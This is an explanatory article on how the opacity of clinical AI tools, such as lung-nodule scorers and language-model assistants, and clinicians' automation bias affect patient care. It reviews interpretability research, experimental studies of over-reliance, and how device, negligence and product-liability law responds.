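# Opacity and automation bias in clinical AI, and how law tries to reduce them

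## What opacity in clinical AI means for doctors and patients

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps doctors and nurses find disease, estimate a patient's risk or choose a treatment. Most of it is clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or recommendations about diagnosis, prevention or treatment. Older decision support followed rules that people wrote, such as a rule to show an alert when two drugs interact. Most newer tools use machine learning. Engineers give a program thousands of past cases with known answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until its outputs fit those answers. The resulting program can be very accurate, but nobody wrote the rule it follows, and often nobody can work out what that rule is.

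A tool is opaque when its user, or the person affected, cannot find out how it reached an output, because of its complexity, commercial secrecy or their own lack of training. Opacity matters partly because doctors have to give reasons for their decisions, as well as get them right. They owe these reasons to colleagues, patients and sometimes courts, and much of the law on medical decisions assumes that they can give them.

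The tools fall into three broad groups. Image readers work on X-rays, CT scans and similar pictures. According to *How AI should be used in radiology*, their main tasks in that field are to outline tissue and lesions, detect critical findings so that urgent cases move up the queue, and help tell one disease from another. Risk scores run inside the electronic health record and use entries such as age, blood results and past diagnoses to estimate the chance of, say, death or a return to hospital within 30 days. Language-model assistants are trained on very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. A doctor can ask one to summarise the research on a drug, draft a discharge letter or suggest possible causes for a set of symptoms.

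Most approved AI devices read medical images. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 531 radiology products among the 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. By the end of 2025, the agency's list had grown to 1,430 devices. Much of doctors' everyday use of AI, however, involves text. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of responding US doctors used at least one AI tool in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist diagnosis.

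### One scan, two readings

Suppose a 63-year-old former smoker has a screening CT scan of the chest. The radiologist sees an eight-millimetre spot in the right lung and reads it as an old scar. The hospital's software draws a box around the same spot, labels it a nodule (a small rounded growth) and gives it a high malignancy score, with no explanation. If the radiologist wrongly follows the software, the patient may have a needless biopsy, and if she wrongly overrules it, a cancer keeps growing. She may also find a shadow worrying when the software has marked nothing.

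Products of this kind are already in routine use. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* (Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 lung-nodule tools that carry the CE mark, which shows that a product meets European Union requirements. Fourteen detect and measure nodules, and nine estimate the risk of malignancy. Of those nine, five use the PanCan model, a published formula whose inputs a doctor can name, and four use an AI-based score. The UK's lung health checks use AI as a second or concurrent reader. Germany's 2024 screening regulation requires computer-assisted detection and volume measurement for every screening scan, so radiologists there cannot choose to work without the software.

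### Complexity, secrecy and lack of training

There are three possible reasons why the radiologist may not know what made the spot score high. The network that produced the score may be too complex for anyone to follow, including its engineers. The maker may be withholding useful facts, such as which hospitals supplied the training scans. Or the facts may be in the manual, but she has never learned how to use them. The distinction matters for law because legislators can require makers to publish what they know and hospitals to train their staff, but neither requirement would make a complex network understandable. Legislators could, however, forbid its use.

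Most of the evidence on secrecy comes from the public summaries that accompany approved devices. Lin and colleagues found that 47% of 691 FDA summaries omitted the study design, 53% omitted the sample size and more than 95% omitted the demographic make-up of the people tested. Six devices had reported data from a randomised trial, and three had reported patient outcomes. Among devices cleared from 2021 on, 19% had an assessment of demographic bias, against 2.5% of earlier ones, but the share with reported results from a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%. The gaps persist in later approvals. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024, fewer than one in five of which had complete public figures for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients a tool correctly flags) and specificity (the share of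 healthy patients it correctly leaves alone).

Public documentation is no better in Europe. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* assessed the public documents for 14 CE-certified radiology products against 55 questions about development, testing, ethics and limits of use. The products scored between 6.4% and 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%, and documentation of the training data was among the main gaps. Published research doesn't fill these gaps. Antonissen and colleagues found no peer-reviewed studies for six of the 16 lung tools they reviewed. Of the 60 studies on the other tools, 27 were independent of the vendor and 15 used scans from more than one manufacturer's machines.

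A device's maker may have run tests that the public summary omits. Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that the FDA publishes what it calls "releasable information" and leaves out most of what makers submit. The regulator may therefore know things that the hospital buying the tool does not. The summaries are among the few regulatory texts that outsiders can easily get. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, hypothesize that even a long and technical summary may give outsiders little help in assessing a device, which they say still needs testing.

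Lack of training is the most ordinary of the three causes. In the American Medical Association's survey, 27% of doctors had received no AI training from any source. Only 11% of those with some training described it as "a lot", or about one doctor in twelve overall. Gaps in training can affect how radiologists use the lung tools, for example. None of the 16 products detects cystic lesions or lesions inside the airways, so the absence of a mark is no evidence about whether such a lesion is present. A radiologist who doesn't know this may conclude that there isn't one. A readable network or a franker maker would not help her if she never looked up what the product covers.

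### Why a network's weights give no clinical reason

Complexity needs a longer explanation, because it survives full disclosure. A deep neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The CT scan enters as a grid of numbers, one for the density of each point in the chest. An artificial neuron takes a small patch of those numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum on if it exceeds zero:

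$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$

Here the $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s are the weights and $b$ is a constant. Many such neurons make up a layer. The next layer performs the same kind of sum on the first layer's results, and so on through many layers, until a final step converts the outcome into the malignancy score, a number between 0 and 1.

Nobody chooses the network's weights, which start out random. In training, the network scores a scan whose diagnosis doctors already know, and a procedure measures how far the score is from the right answer and moves each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After very many of these corrections, the scores fit the known answers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out at the start of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research into the inner workings of networks, engineers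 design this procedure but do not decide what the network learns from it.

Now suppose the maker hands over the complete list of weights. With enough patience, the radiologist could repeat the calculation and confirm that the spot scores 0.8, but she still could not explain the score in her report. A weight of 0.037 between a neuron in the ninth layer and another in the tenth is a multiplier, and the quantities it connects have no names. She wants to know whether the score rose because of the spot's ragged edge, its density or the damaged tissue around it, and the list has no entry for any of these.

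Barez and colleagues explain why attempts to label each neuron by what it responds to often fail. A single neuron tends to respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, a property called polysemanticity. For example, a neuron that responds to ragged edges might respond just as strongly to the shadow of a rib. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using the same neurons for several concepts. One concept may also be spread across many neurons, and some of the patterns a network uses may match no category that doctors have a word for.

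A common substitute is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. On the disputed scan, the map would presumably highlight the spot. The radiologist already knew that the spot was in question, and she still would not know what about it raised the score. Barez and colleagues raise the more basic problem that heat maps may be unreliable. Different methods can produce substantially different maps for the same prediction, and studies have found some methods insensitive to the network's parameters, so their maps cannot show what those parameters do.

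Researchers have begun to separate the signals. One method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's internal numbers as a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports the promising result that networks trained on medical images without labels contain structure that follows anatomy, and that the method can express this structure as features people can describe in words. These features still fall short of explaining one patient's score. Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may be illusory or play no causal part in the output, and that researchers can find one genuine pathway while missing others that contribute as much.

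Language-model assistants are opaque too, even though they can write out a rationale on request. They produce the rationale through the same sort of arithmetic as the advice, and it may not match the calculation that produced the advice. The doctor therefore has to check the rationale as well.

### The model that learned that asthma lowers risk

A much-cited case from pneumonia care shows what can hide inside such a model. In the mid-1990s a large US project set out to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, told the story in 2015. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a traditional statistical formula. (The AUC is the chance that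 a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1.)

The researchers also tried a less accurate program that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If doctors had relied on a model trained on those records and sent asthmatic patients home, those patients would have lost the treatment that had kept others like them alive.

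The team reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern from the same data. They could have fixed this, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthmatic patients. But they decided not to use the networks on patients because they couldn't tell what else might need fixing. If pregnant women had also received more aggressive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person can find the weight it gives to asthma and change it.

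Ordinary testing would probably have missed the error. Asthmatic patients in a test set drawn from the same records would have received the same intensive care, so predicting low risk for them would have counted as correct.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the original data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 items of information on each. They used a generalised additive model, which has the form

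$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$

where $E[y]$ is the predicted probability of death, $g$ converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, $\beta_0$ is a baseline and each $f$ is a curve that shows how much one named item raises or lowers the risk. The curve for age, for example, runs from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those of 85 and over. The team added ten terms for pairs of items, which a reader can inspect as coloured grids. The model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. In the 1990s the neural networks had beaten logistic regression on these patients by about 0.02, so the readable model recovered most of their advantage.

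It also made the asthma pattern easy to see, and the team could delete the term or redraw it. The curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also pointed downwards, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team now believes that the network of the 1990s had learned misleading patterns about chest pain and heart disease too. Nobody noticed them because the rule-based program happened to produce no rule about either condition.

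The case is strong evidence that an accurate model can contain a dangerous error that its users cannot see, but weaker evidence that readable models solve the problem. People with medical knowledge still had to recognise that the asthma curve was wrong, and they could only suspect a problem with chest pain. The model's inputs were also named items from a patient's chart, whereas a CT scan consists of millions of density values, and a radiologist could learn nothing from a separate curve for each one.

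### What doctors, patients and claimants lose

Opacity deprives doctors of the means to decide when to doubt a tool's output, yet the law still tends to make them responsible for catching its mistakes. Chin, Blake and Rizzi, in *Civil Liability for AI Clinical Tools in Western Australia*, cite the legal scholar Megan Prictor's conclusion that Australian law still centres on clinicians' duty to decide for themselves and to intercept flawed recommendations. Contaldo, Pasceri and colleagues (2024), in *AI in Radiology*, argue that radiologists need not follow the mathematics and can judge a tool by its sensitivity and specificity, as they would a clinical test. This is sound advice, but those figures describe a tool's record over many patients. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, a radiologist can't tell from the figures which five outputs are wrong.

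She also loses the ability to defend her decision. Sablone, Bellino and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, compare AI outputs with clinical guidelines, which are also used to guide doctors' decisions. A guideline rests on published studies and stated reasoning, so a doctor can judge whether it fits her patient. She can't do that with an opaque score. If a colleague asks why she sent the former smoker for a biopsy, the radiologist can answer only that the software scored the spot high. If she disregarded the score and did not send him, her position may be harder still. According to Contaldo and colleagues, the law requires doctors who disregard a model's prediction to show that their choice was rational and in line with what a competent practitioner would do.

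Patients cannot properly weigh a recommendation without knowing the reasons for it. A patient might accept a biopsy if a spot on the lung has a ragged edge, but prefer a repeat scan in three months if the only concern is that he smokes. The score does not show which reason applies. A second opinion helps less than usual if the second doctor sees the same score from the same tool. Patients also cannot contest reasoning that is hidden from them. Chin and colleagues describe a study by Ziad Obermeyer and others of a widely used US risk score that treated past health spending as a measure of health. Because access to care is unequal, the score understated the needs of Black patients. No individual patient could have discovered this from their own result. Sablone and colleagues advise doctors to tell patients about the opaque aspects of a tool, which is a matter for consent law.

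Opacity may be hardest on an injured claimant. Suppose the spot was cancer, but this time the software gave it a low score and nobody treated it. The cause might lie in the training scans, a software update, the hospital's scanner settings or the radiologist's reading, and each possible defendant can blame another. Chin and colleagues observe that the complexity of these tools complicates fault, causation and the fair division of responsibility. Rules on proof in court determine how much of that burden the claimant carries. Even if nobody can interpret the network, disclosure of test results, update logs and a record of what appeared on the radiologist's screen would help, because the claimant can use them to find where things went wrong.

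### How opacity can feed automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. It leads to commission errors, in which a clinician acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a clinician fails to act because the tool raised no alert.

Opacity can strengthen this tendency by making an output harder to check than to accept. If the software gave a reason for its score, such as a ragged edge, the radiologist could look at the edge and agree or disagree. With only a score, she can reread the scan and then decide whether to trust her own reading or the software's. Having to justify disagreement pushes her toward the software's reading, since few people ask a doctor why she agreed with an approved device. Anderson (2025), in *AI in the NHS*, likewise suggests that clinicians may hesitate to override a recommendation when they cannot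 see how the tool arrived at it.

This mechanism is plausible, but it needs to be measured. Opacity could just as well lead a wary doctor to ignore a good tool. Experiments on over-reliance, which means following a tool when it is wrong and the user could have known better, provide direct evidence about which effect is stronger.

### Device approval, negligence and product liability

Device law decides whether a tool may go on sale. In the EU, diagnostic software counts as a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation. Its maker must provide clinical evidence, obtain a CE mark and monitor the product in use. These duties all relate to the product's "intended purpose", which the maker itself states in the label, instructions and sales material. The EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, which include most AI medical devices. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system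 and places it on the market, from the deployer, such as a hospital, which uses it. The United States has three routes to market. The 510(k) route requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. Premarket Approval, the strictest route, is for devices that could do serious harm. Lin and colleagues found that 668 of the 691 AI devices they studied had come through 510(k), which does not require independent clinical evidence for every new product. When Anderson wrote in April 2025, the UK had no dedicated AI statute and relied on its own device regulations and on data protection, equality and human rights law.

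Negligence law deals with careless conduct after a patient has been harmed. The claimant must prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care (the level of skill and caution the law demands) and thereby caused the injury. Contaldo and colleagues note that in common-law countries the profession itself sets that standard. For the radiologist, the issue would be whether a competent colleague might also have overruled the software. Sablone and colleagues point out that doctors who keep to established practice are safe from liability, which gives them a motive to reject AI recommendations that depart from it and can leave patients worse off. As AI tools become part of established practice, the same motive could lead doctors to agree with them.

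Product liability law holds a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product, usually without proof of fault. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. The claimant must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, and opacity makes both harder to prove. In the US, the learned intermediary doctrine lets the maker of a medical product meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then weighs the risks for the patient. This shields makers from some claims, but it assumes that the doctor understands the product well enough to weigh its risks.

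### Five views of what law should do

Lawyers, doctors and scholars disagree about where the law should intervene. Some would require tools to show clinicians the basis of each recommendation, so that a radiologist, for example, could judge a score by the reasons for it. Supporters of human oversight would rely on a named person with the knowledge and authority to question, overrule or stop the tool. Others would accept opacity and have regulators approve tools on tested performance, much as they approve drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. Reformers of liability would shift the cost of errors from clinicians to the makers and hospitals that design, choose and maintain the tools. Patient advocates would tell people when AI was used in their care and give them the right to question or refuse it.

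## How automation bias leads clinicians to over-rely on AI

Opacity may strengthen automation bias, but the bias existed before machine learning. People show it even with simple tools whose rules they could look up, such as drug interaction alerts.

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, in research on pilots. Airlines had automated much of the cockpit work and expected fewer accidents. *Black Box Warning* recounts that crashes continued, partly because crews became complacent and imperfect automated guidance impaired their decisions. In Mosier and Skitka's account, pilots relied on cues from the machine instead of looking for information and weighing it.

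For some years researchers studied complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, separately from automation bias, meaning poor decisions made with its advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and proposed a single model centred on attention. People became complacent when manual tasks competed with the automated one for their attention. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies with a focus on healthcare. Most of the research showed that decision support improved performance overall. Incorrect advice, however, raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so a clinician who would have erred in 20 out of 100 such cases would err in about 25.

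### Why clinicians stop checking

Checking takes attention, and a radiologist with a long list of scans can't give each one the same care. Software that draws boxes around suspicious spots directs her attention to them, but it also gives the unintended impression that the rest of the image needs less of her time.

She also relies on mental shortcuts, as everyone does. "Go with the software" is a good rule of thumb if the software is usually right, and it saves effort on every case. But she may miss an exception if she follows the rule instead of looking for evidence against the software's answer. A score can also affect what she looks for. Once the software has labelled a spot as probably malignant, she may look harder for a ragged edge than for signs of an old scar.

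People often put less effort into a shared task because they expect someone else to catch what they miss, and the same can happen when they share a task with software. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* raises the possibility that clinicians who stop looking for confirming evidence are passing responsibility for the decision to the machine. The tool's maker, meanwhile, may have designed it on the assumption that a doctor checks every output. If so, errors can go uncaught because the clinician and the maker are each relying on the other to prevent them.

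Finally, making a tool more accurate can make its remaining errors harder to catch, because clinicians come to trust it. If a tool is right 98 times in 100, a radiologist who checks every result will find nothing wrong in 98 of them. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes people as least likely to catch errors when a system has generally been reliable and they are juggling several tasks near the end of a shift. The effect is reportedly strongest when the tool indicates that a case is normal.

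*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls it plausible that the fluent, assured prose of language models makes automation bias more likely by conveying more confidence than the answer deserves. The review found no study that had tested this directly.

### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that produced both commission and omission errors. In it, 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list included one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. In some scenarios the system gave no alerts, in some it correctly flagged the dangerous drug, and in others it did not flag the dangerous drug but warned against a safe one.

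With no alerts, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios. Correct alerts cut this to 8%. When the system was on but failed to flag the danger, they missed it in 78%, so they did worse with a faulty system than with none. False warnings had an even larger effect. Students left out the safe drug in 64% of the scenarios where the system warned against it, compared with 7% without alerts. They could open a standard drug reference at any point, and the researchers had told them to double-check the alerts because a few had been wrong.

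Lyell and colleagues also interrupted the students during some scenarios and made others longer and more complicated, but neither change made the bias worse. This does not fit well with the idea that overload is the main cause. They point to earlier experiments in which some people looked up everything they needed to see that the advice was wrong and followed it anyway, a pattern researchers call "looking but not seeing". Making clinicians look up the right information may not be enough if they already have an answer in mind when they read it.

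A pilot experiment in breast screening suggests that readers miss more cancers when an AI tool fails to flag them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes the experiment, which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham published in July 2026. Ten readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their gaze. In the 14 of 60 cases where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. They also fixed their gaze on points in the image slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). These differences are consistent with reduced scrutiny, but they look too small to explain all of the 32-percentage-point fall. Readers may also have seen the cancer and dismissed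 it because the software had not flagged it.

False alarms did not mislead these readers. On healthy patients whom the tool had wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. This may be because each mark carried a score out of 100, and a low score can reassure the reader. On one normal mammogram with three marks scoring 35 or less, the number of readers who wanted to recall the patient fell from six to two. The students in the prescribing experiment saw a plain warning, with no indication of how likely it was to be correct. This suggests that the form of an alert affects which kind of error it causes, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

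### Anchoring and justified trust

Some shifts toward a tool's output come from anchoring rather than automation bias. Anchoring is the pull that an initial piece of information, especially a number, exerts on later estimates. The number can come from any source and can even be irrelevant. A radiologist who hears a colleague guess that a nodule measures ten millimetres may drift toward ten in her own measurement, even if she does not trust the colleague at all. Automation bias involves only automated systems, but it also includes failing to look when a system gives no output.

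Researchers often measure the pull with the weight of advice:

$\omega = \dfrac{F - I}{A - I}$

Here $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ is the advice and $F$ is the final estimate. If a pathologist first estimates the share of tumour cells in a sample at 20%, the software gives 40% and she settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

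Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured both biases in the same people. Twenty-eight pathology staff, 25 of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with predictions from a working AI model. They saw a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. The model was accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on many of the others.

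The pathologists anchored moderately on the AI. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. Moving about halfway toward independent advice is often sensible, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, so these weights alone don't show that the pathologists made a mistake. More worryingly, the AI still influenced their estimates when its predictions were poor, though less strongly.

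The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, because direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, participants moved their estimate across that threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases give the study's main automation bias rate of 7%.

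Time pressure did not change the number of harmful reversals, which was 19 both with and without the countdown. But in those cases, final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and participants relied more on the AI's predictions overall when under time pressure. With so few reversals, the difference in severity is only suggestive. Some reversals may not be due to the AI, because a pathologist who judges an image by eye may give a different answer two weeks later, and nobody repeated the task unaided. Overall, the AI still reduced average error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

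Justified trust is hard to distinguish from automation bias because both can lead to the same decision. Suppose a radiologist answers a question with two possible answers correctly in 80% of cases, her software does so in 90%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. In 100 cases, she can expect to be right alone in 8 and the software in 18. If she knows nothing else about a disagreement, the software has a 69% chance (18 out of 26) of being right, so she is better off following it.

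A clinician over-relies on AI when she accepts its answer despite having, or being easily able to find, evidence that it could be wrong. For example, the software may not detect lesions inside the airways, or an old scan may show the same spot unchanged for ten years. Ignoring such evidence is automation bias, but a clinician who lacked it may have made a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Experiments that count every wrong answer a clinician adopts as automation bias will therefore include some reasonable decisions.

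### What happens when the advice is wrong

The experiment on AI and automation bias in radiology that later writers cite most readily is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast imaging. They saw a suggested category for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

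When the suggestion was right, readers at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers did so in 20% of cases, moderately experienced readers in 25% and very experienced readers in 46%. The advice may not account for the whole gap, because the comparison is between mammograms with right and wrong suggestions and does not show how the same readers would have done without a suggestion on the 12 mammograms.

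In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' answers before and after they saw an AI's answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, making 736 decisions in all. They first answered each question alone. Then they saw an answer from a language-model assistant that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. After judging whether the citations supported that answer, they could change their own.

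Physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the assistant's answers. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the 171 decisions where the physician was wrong and the assistant right, physicians accepted the correction 64.3% of the time. In the 48 where the physician was right and the assistant wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time, so they gave up a right answer in just over a third of these decisions. Because there were only 48, the true rate at which physicians keep a right answer could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly four-fifths.

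Chanda and colleagues do not read this as blind deference, which would have pushed the rate of resistance toward zero. The physicians weighed the evidence, as careful doctors should, but the citations partly misled them. When they thought that none of the citations supported a wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought at least one did, they kept it in only 8 of 23.

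*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether physicians notice over time that a tool is wrong. The participants were recruited online and said they worked as doctors. The analysis covered the 223 who passed attention checks, 105 in one experiment and 118 in the other. Each treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups. After each decision, the physician learned whether the patient had recovered.

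In one experiment, 70% of patients who received a drug recovered, compared with 20% of untreated patients, regardless of whether they were labeled "high" or "low". Physicians gave the drug to 89% of "high" patients but only 56% of "low" patients. That amounts to about ten more untreated patients per physician in the "low" group and, at the experiment's recovery rates, about five fewer recoveries. Physicians also rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where 50 was correct. Their ratings averaged 69.5 for the "high" group and 51 for the "low" group, so they undertreated the "low" group even though they judged the drug's effectiveness for it almost correctly.

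In the other experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. Physicians rated it 67.6 for the "high" group and 47.2 for the "low" group, and gave it to 78% of patients in the "high" group and 37% in the "low" group. Part of this error is unrelated to AI, because a high rate of natural recovery makes a useless drug look effective, but the difference between the groups comes from the label.

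It is less certain that the gap arose because the labels came from an AI. Neither experiment included patients whose label came from another source, and the same team had earlier found a similar pattern among members of the public. Vinas and colleagues also concede that the physicians may have been reasonable to defer to the AI. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had not been told whether the AI was validated or experimental. Their lack of information is a better excuse for their early treatment decisions than for the ratings they gave at the end, after seeing 60 outcomes that contradicted the labels.

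### How average accuracy can hide the harm

A made-up example shows how a tool can help overall and still do harm in the cases where it fails. Unaided clinicians are right 80% of the time. The tool is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. Clinicians adopt 60% of its useful corrections and give up 30% of their own right answers when the tool is wrong. (The behaviour of the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment was close to this, at 64% and 35%.) If they never change an answer that the tool agrees with, 1,000 cases divide as follows:

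| Situation | Cases | Right unaided | Right with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician and tool both right | 720 | 720 | 720 |
| Clinician wrong, tool right | 180 | 0 | 108 |
| Clinician right, tool wrong | 80 | 80 | 56 |
| Clinician and tool both wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 | 884 |

Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 88.4%. In the 100 cases where the tool is wrong, it falls from 80% to 56%. The tool leads to 108 corrections and 24 new errors. (The total is also a little below the 90% that the tool would reach alone, which bears on how much a clinician's final say adds.)

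In general, if clinicians are right with probability $c$, the tool is right with probability $t$, clinicians adopt a share $a$ of useful corrections and give up a share $g$ of their own right answers when the tool is wrong, accuracy with the tool is

$ct + (1-c)\,t\,a + c\,(1-t)(1-g)$

With the figures above, overall accuracy is 0.72 + 0.108 + 0.056 = 0.884. Suppose the tool improves until it is right 98% of the time, and clinicians, trusting it more, adopt 90% of its useful corrections and give up 70% of their own right answers when it errs. By the same formula, overall accuracy rises to 96.5%, while accuracy in the cases the tool gets wrong falls to 24%. Patients as a group are much better off, but those whose cases the tool gets wrong have lost most of the protection that a doctor's judgement used to give.

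The tool's errors are probably not independent of the radiologists' own. If it fails on the same faint or unusual lesions that radiologists misread, it will lead them to abandon fewer correct readings, but it will also correct fewer of their mistakes. Its errors may also cluster in one group of patients, such as those left out of the training data. That group could then be worse off with the tool even as the hospital's average improves.

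### Why estimates of its size differ

Much of the disagreement over the size of automation bias comes from researchers using different denominators. In the worked example, clinicians give up 24 right answers. The same 24 answers can be reported as 2.4% of all 1,000 cases, as 30% of the 80 cases in which this could happen, or as a 120% increase in errors, from 20 to 44, in the 100 cases where the tool is wrong.

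Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. Goddard and colleagues' review reported 6% to 11% for reversals of this kind. The roughly one-third in Chanda and colleagues' experiment is a share of only those decisions in which the physician was initially right. Because the denominators differ, these figures don't show that dermatologists are five times as prone to automation bias as pathologists.

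The experiments also differ in what they asked people to do. Rosbach and Chanda's participants gave their own answers before they saw the AI's, which may have made them more willing to defend those answers. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's suggestion as they read the images, after it had given them ten correct suggestions in a row. Advice also influences people more on hard questions, and experimenters who want measurable errors will tend to choose those.

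### Who is most affected

Inexperienced clinicians are usually the most prone to over-relying on AI. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the least experienced radiologists scored lower than the others and were more likely to follow a suggestion that wrongly raised a mammogram's category. Among Rosbach's pathologists, reliance on the AI fell modestly with each step up in years of experience. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also describes more false agreement with AI among non-specialists and junior trainees. Experience does not remove the problem, since even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study were right on fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions. Hospitals that introduce a tool to support night shifts run by junior doctors may be using it where it can help most, but the staff there may also be the least likely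 to question its errors.

Pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. Agreement with the software may have raised their confidence, or confidence may have made them less careful, and the data cannot show which. Scepticism toward AI did not clearly protect clinicians from over-relying on it. In the experiment where Vinas and colleagues asked about attitudes, neither physicians' general views of AI nor their opinion of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

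Automation bias may also depend on how hard an output is to check, though the evidence is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that the bias increases as outputs become harder to corroborate. This supports the suggestion that opacity increases the bias, because an unexplained score gives a doctor little to check. But when Lyell and colleagues made their cases harder to verify by adding more drugs and patient details, the students' over-reliance stayed much the same.

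### The limits of invented cases

Most of these findings come from vignettes, which are short written cases or stored images with a known answer. With vignettes, researchers can make a tool give wrong answers on purpose without endangering anyone, and can compare decisions made with and without the tool. Researchers would not deliberately introduce errors in a working hospital, and they often cannot make that comparison there.

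These studies are less realistic than ordinary practice, and it is hard to tell whether they overstate or understate the bias. Some features probably exaggerate it. Dratsch and colleagues' simulated tool was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, and *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying their figures to ordinary practice. Forty of the 60 cases in the Nottingham analysis contained a cancer, a far higher share than readers see in screening. Participants usually can't order another test, ask a colleague or call the patient back, all of which give doctors in practice a chance to discover a mistake. Their mistakes also can't harm a patient or lead to a lawsuit.

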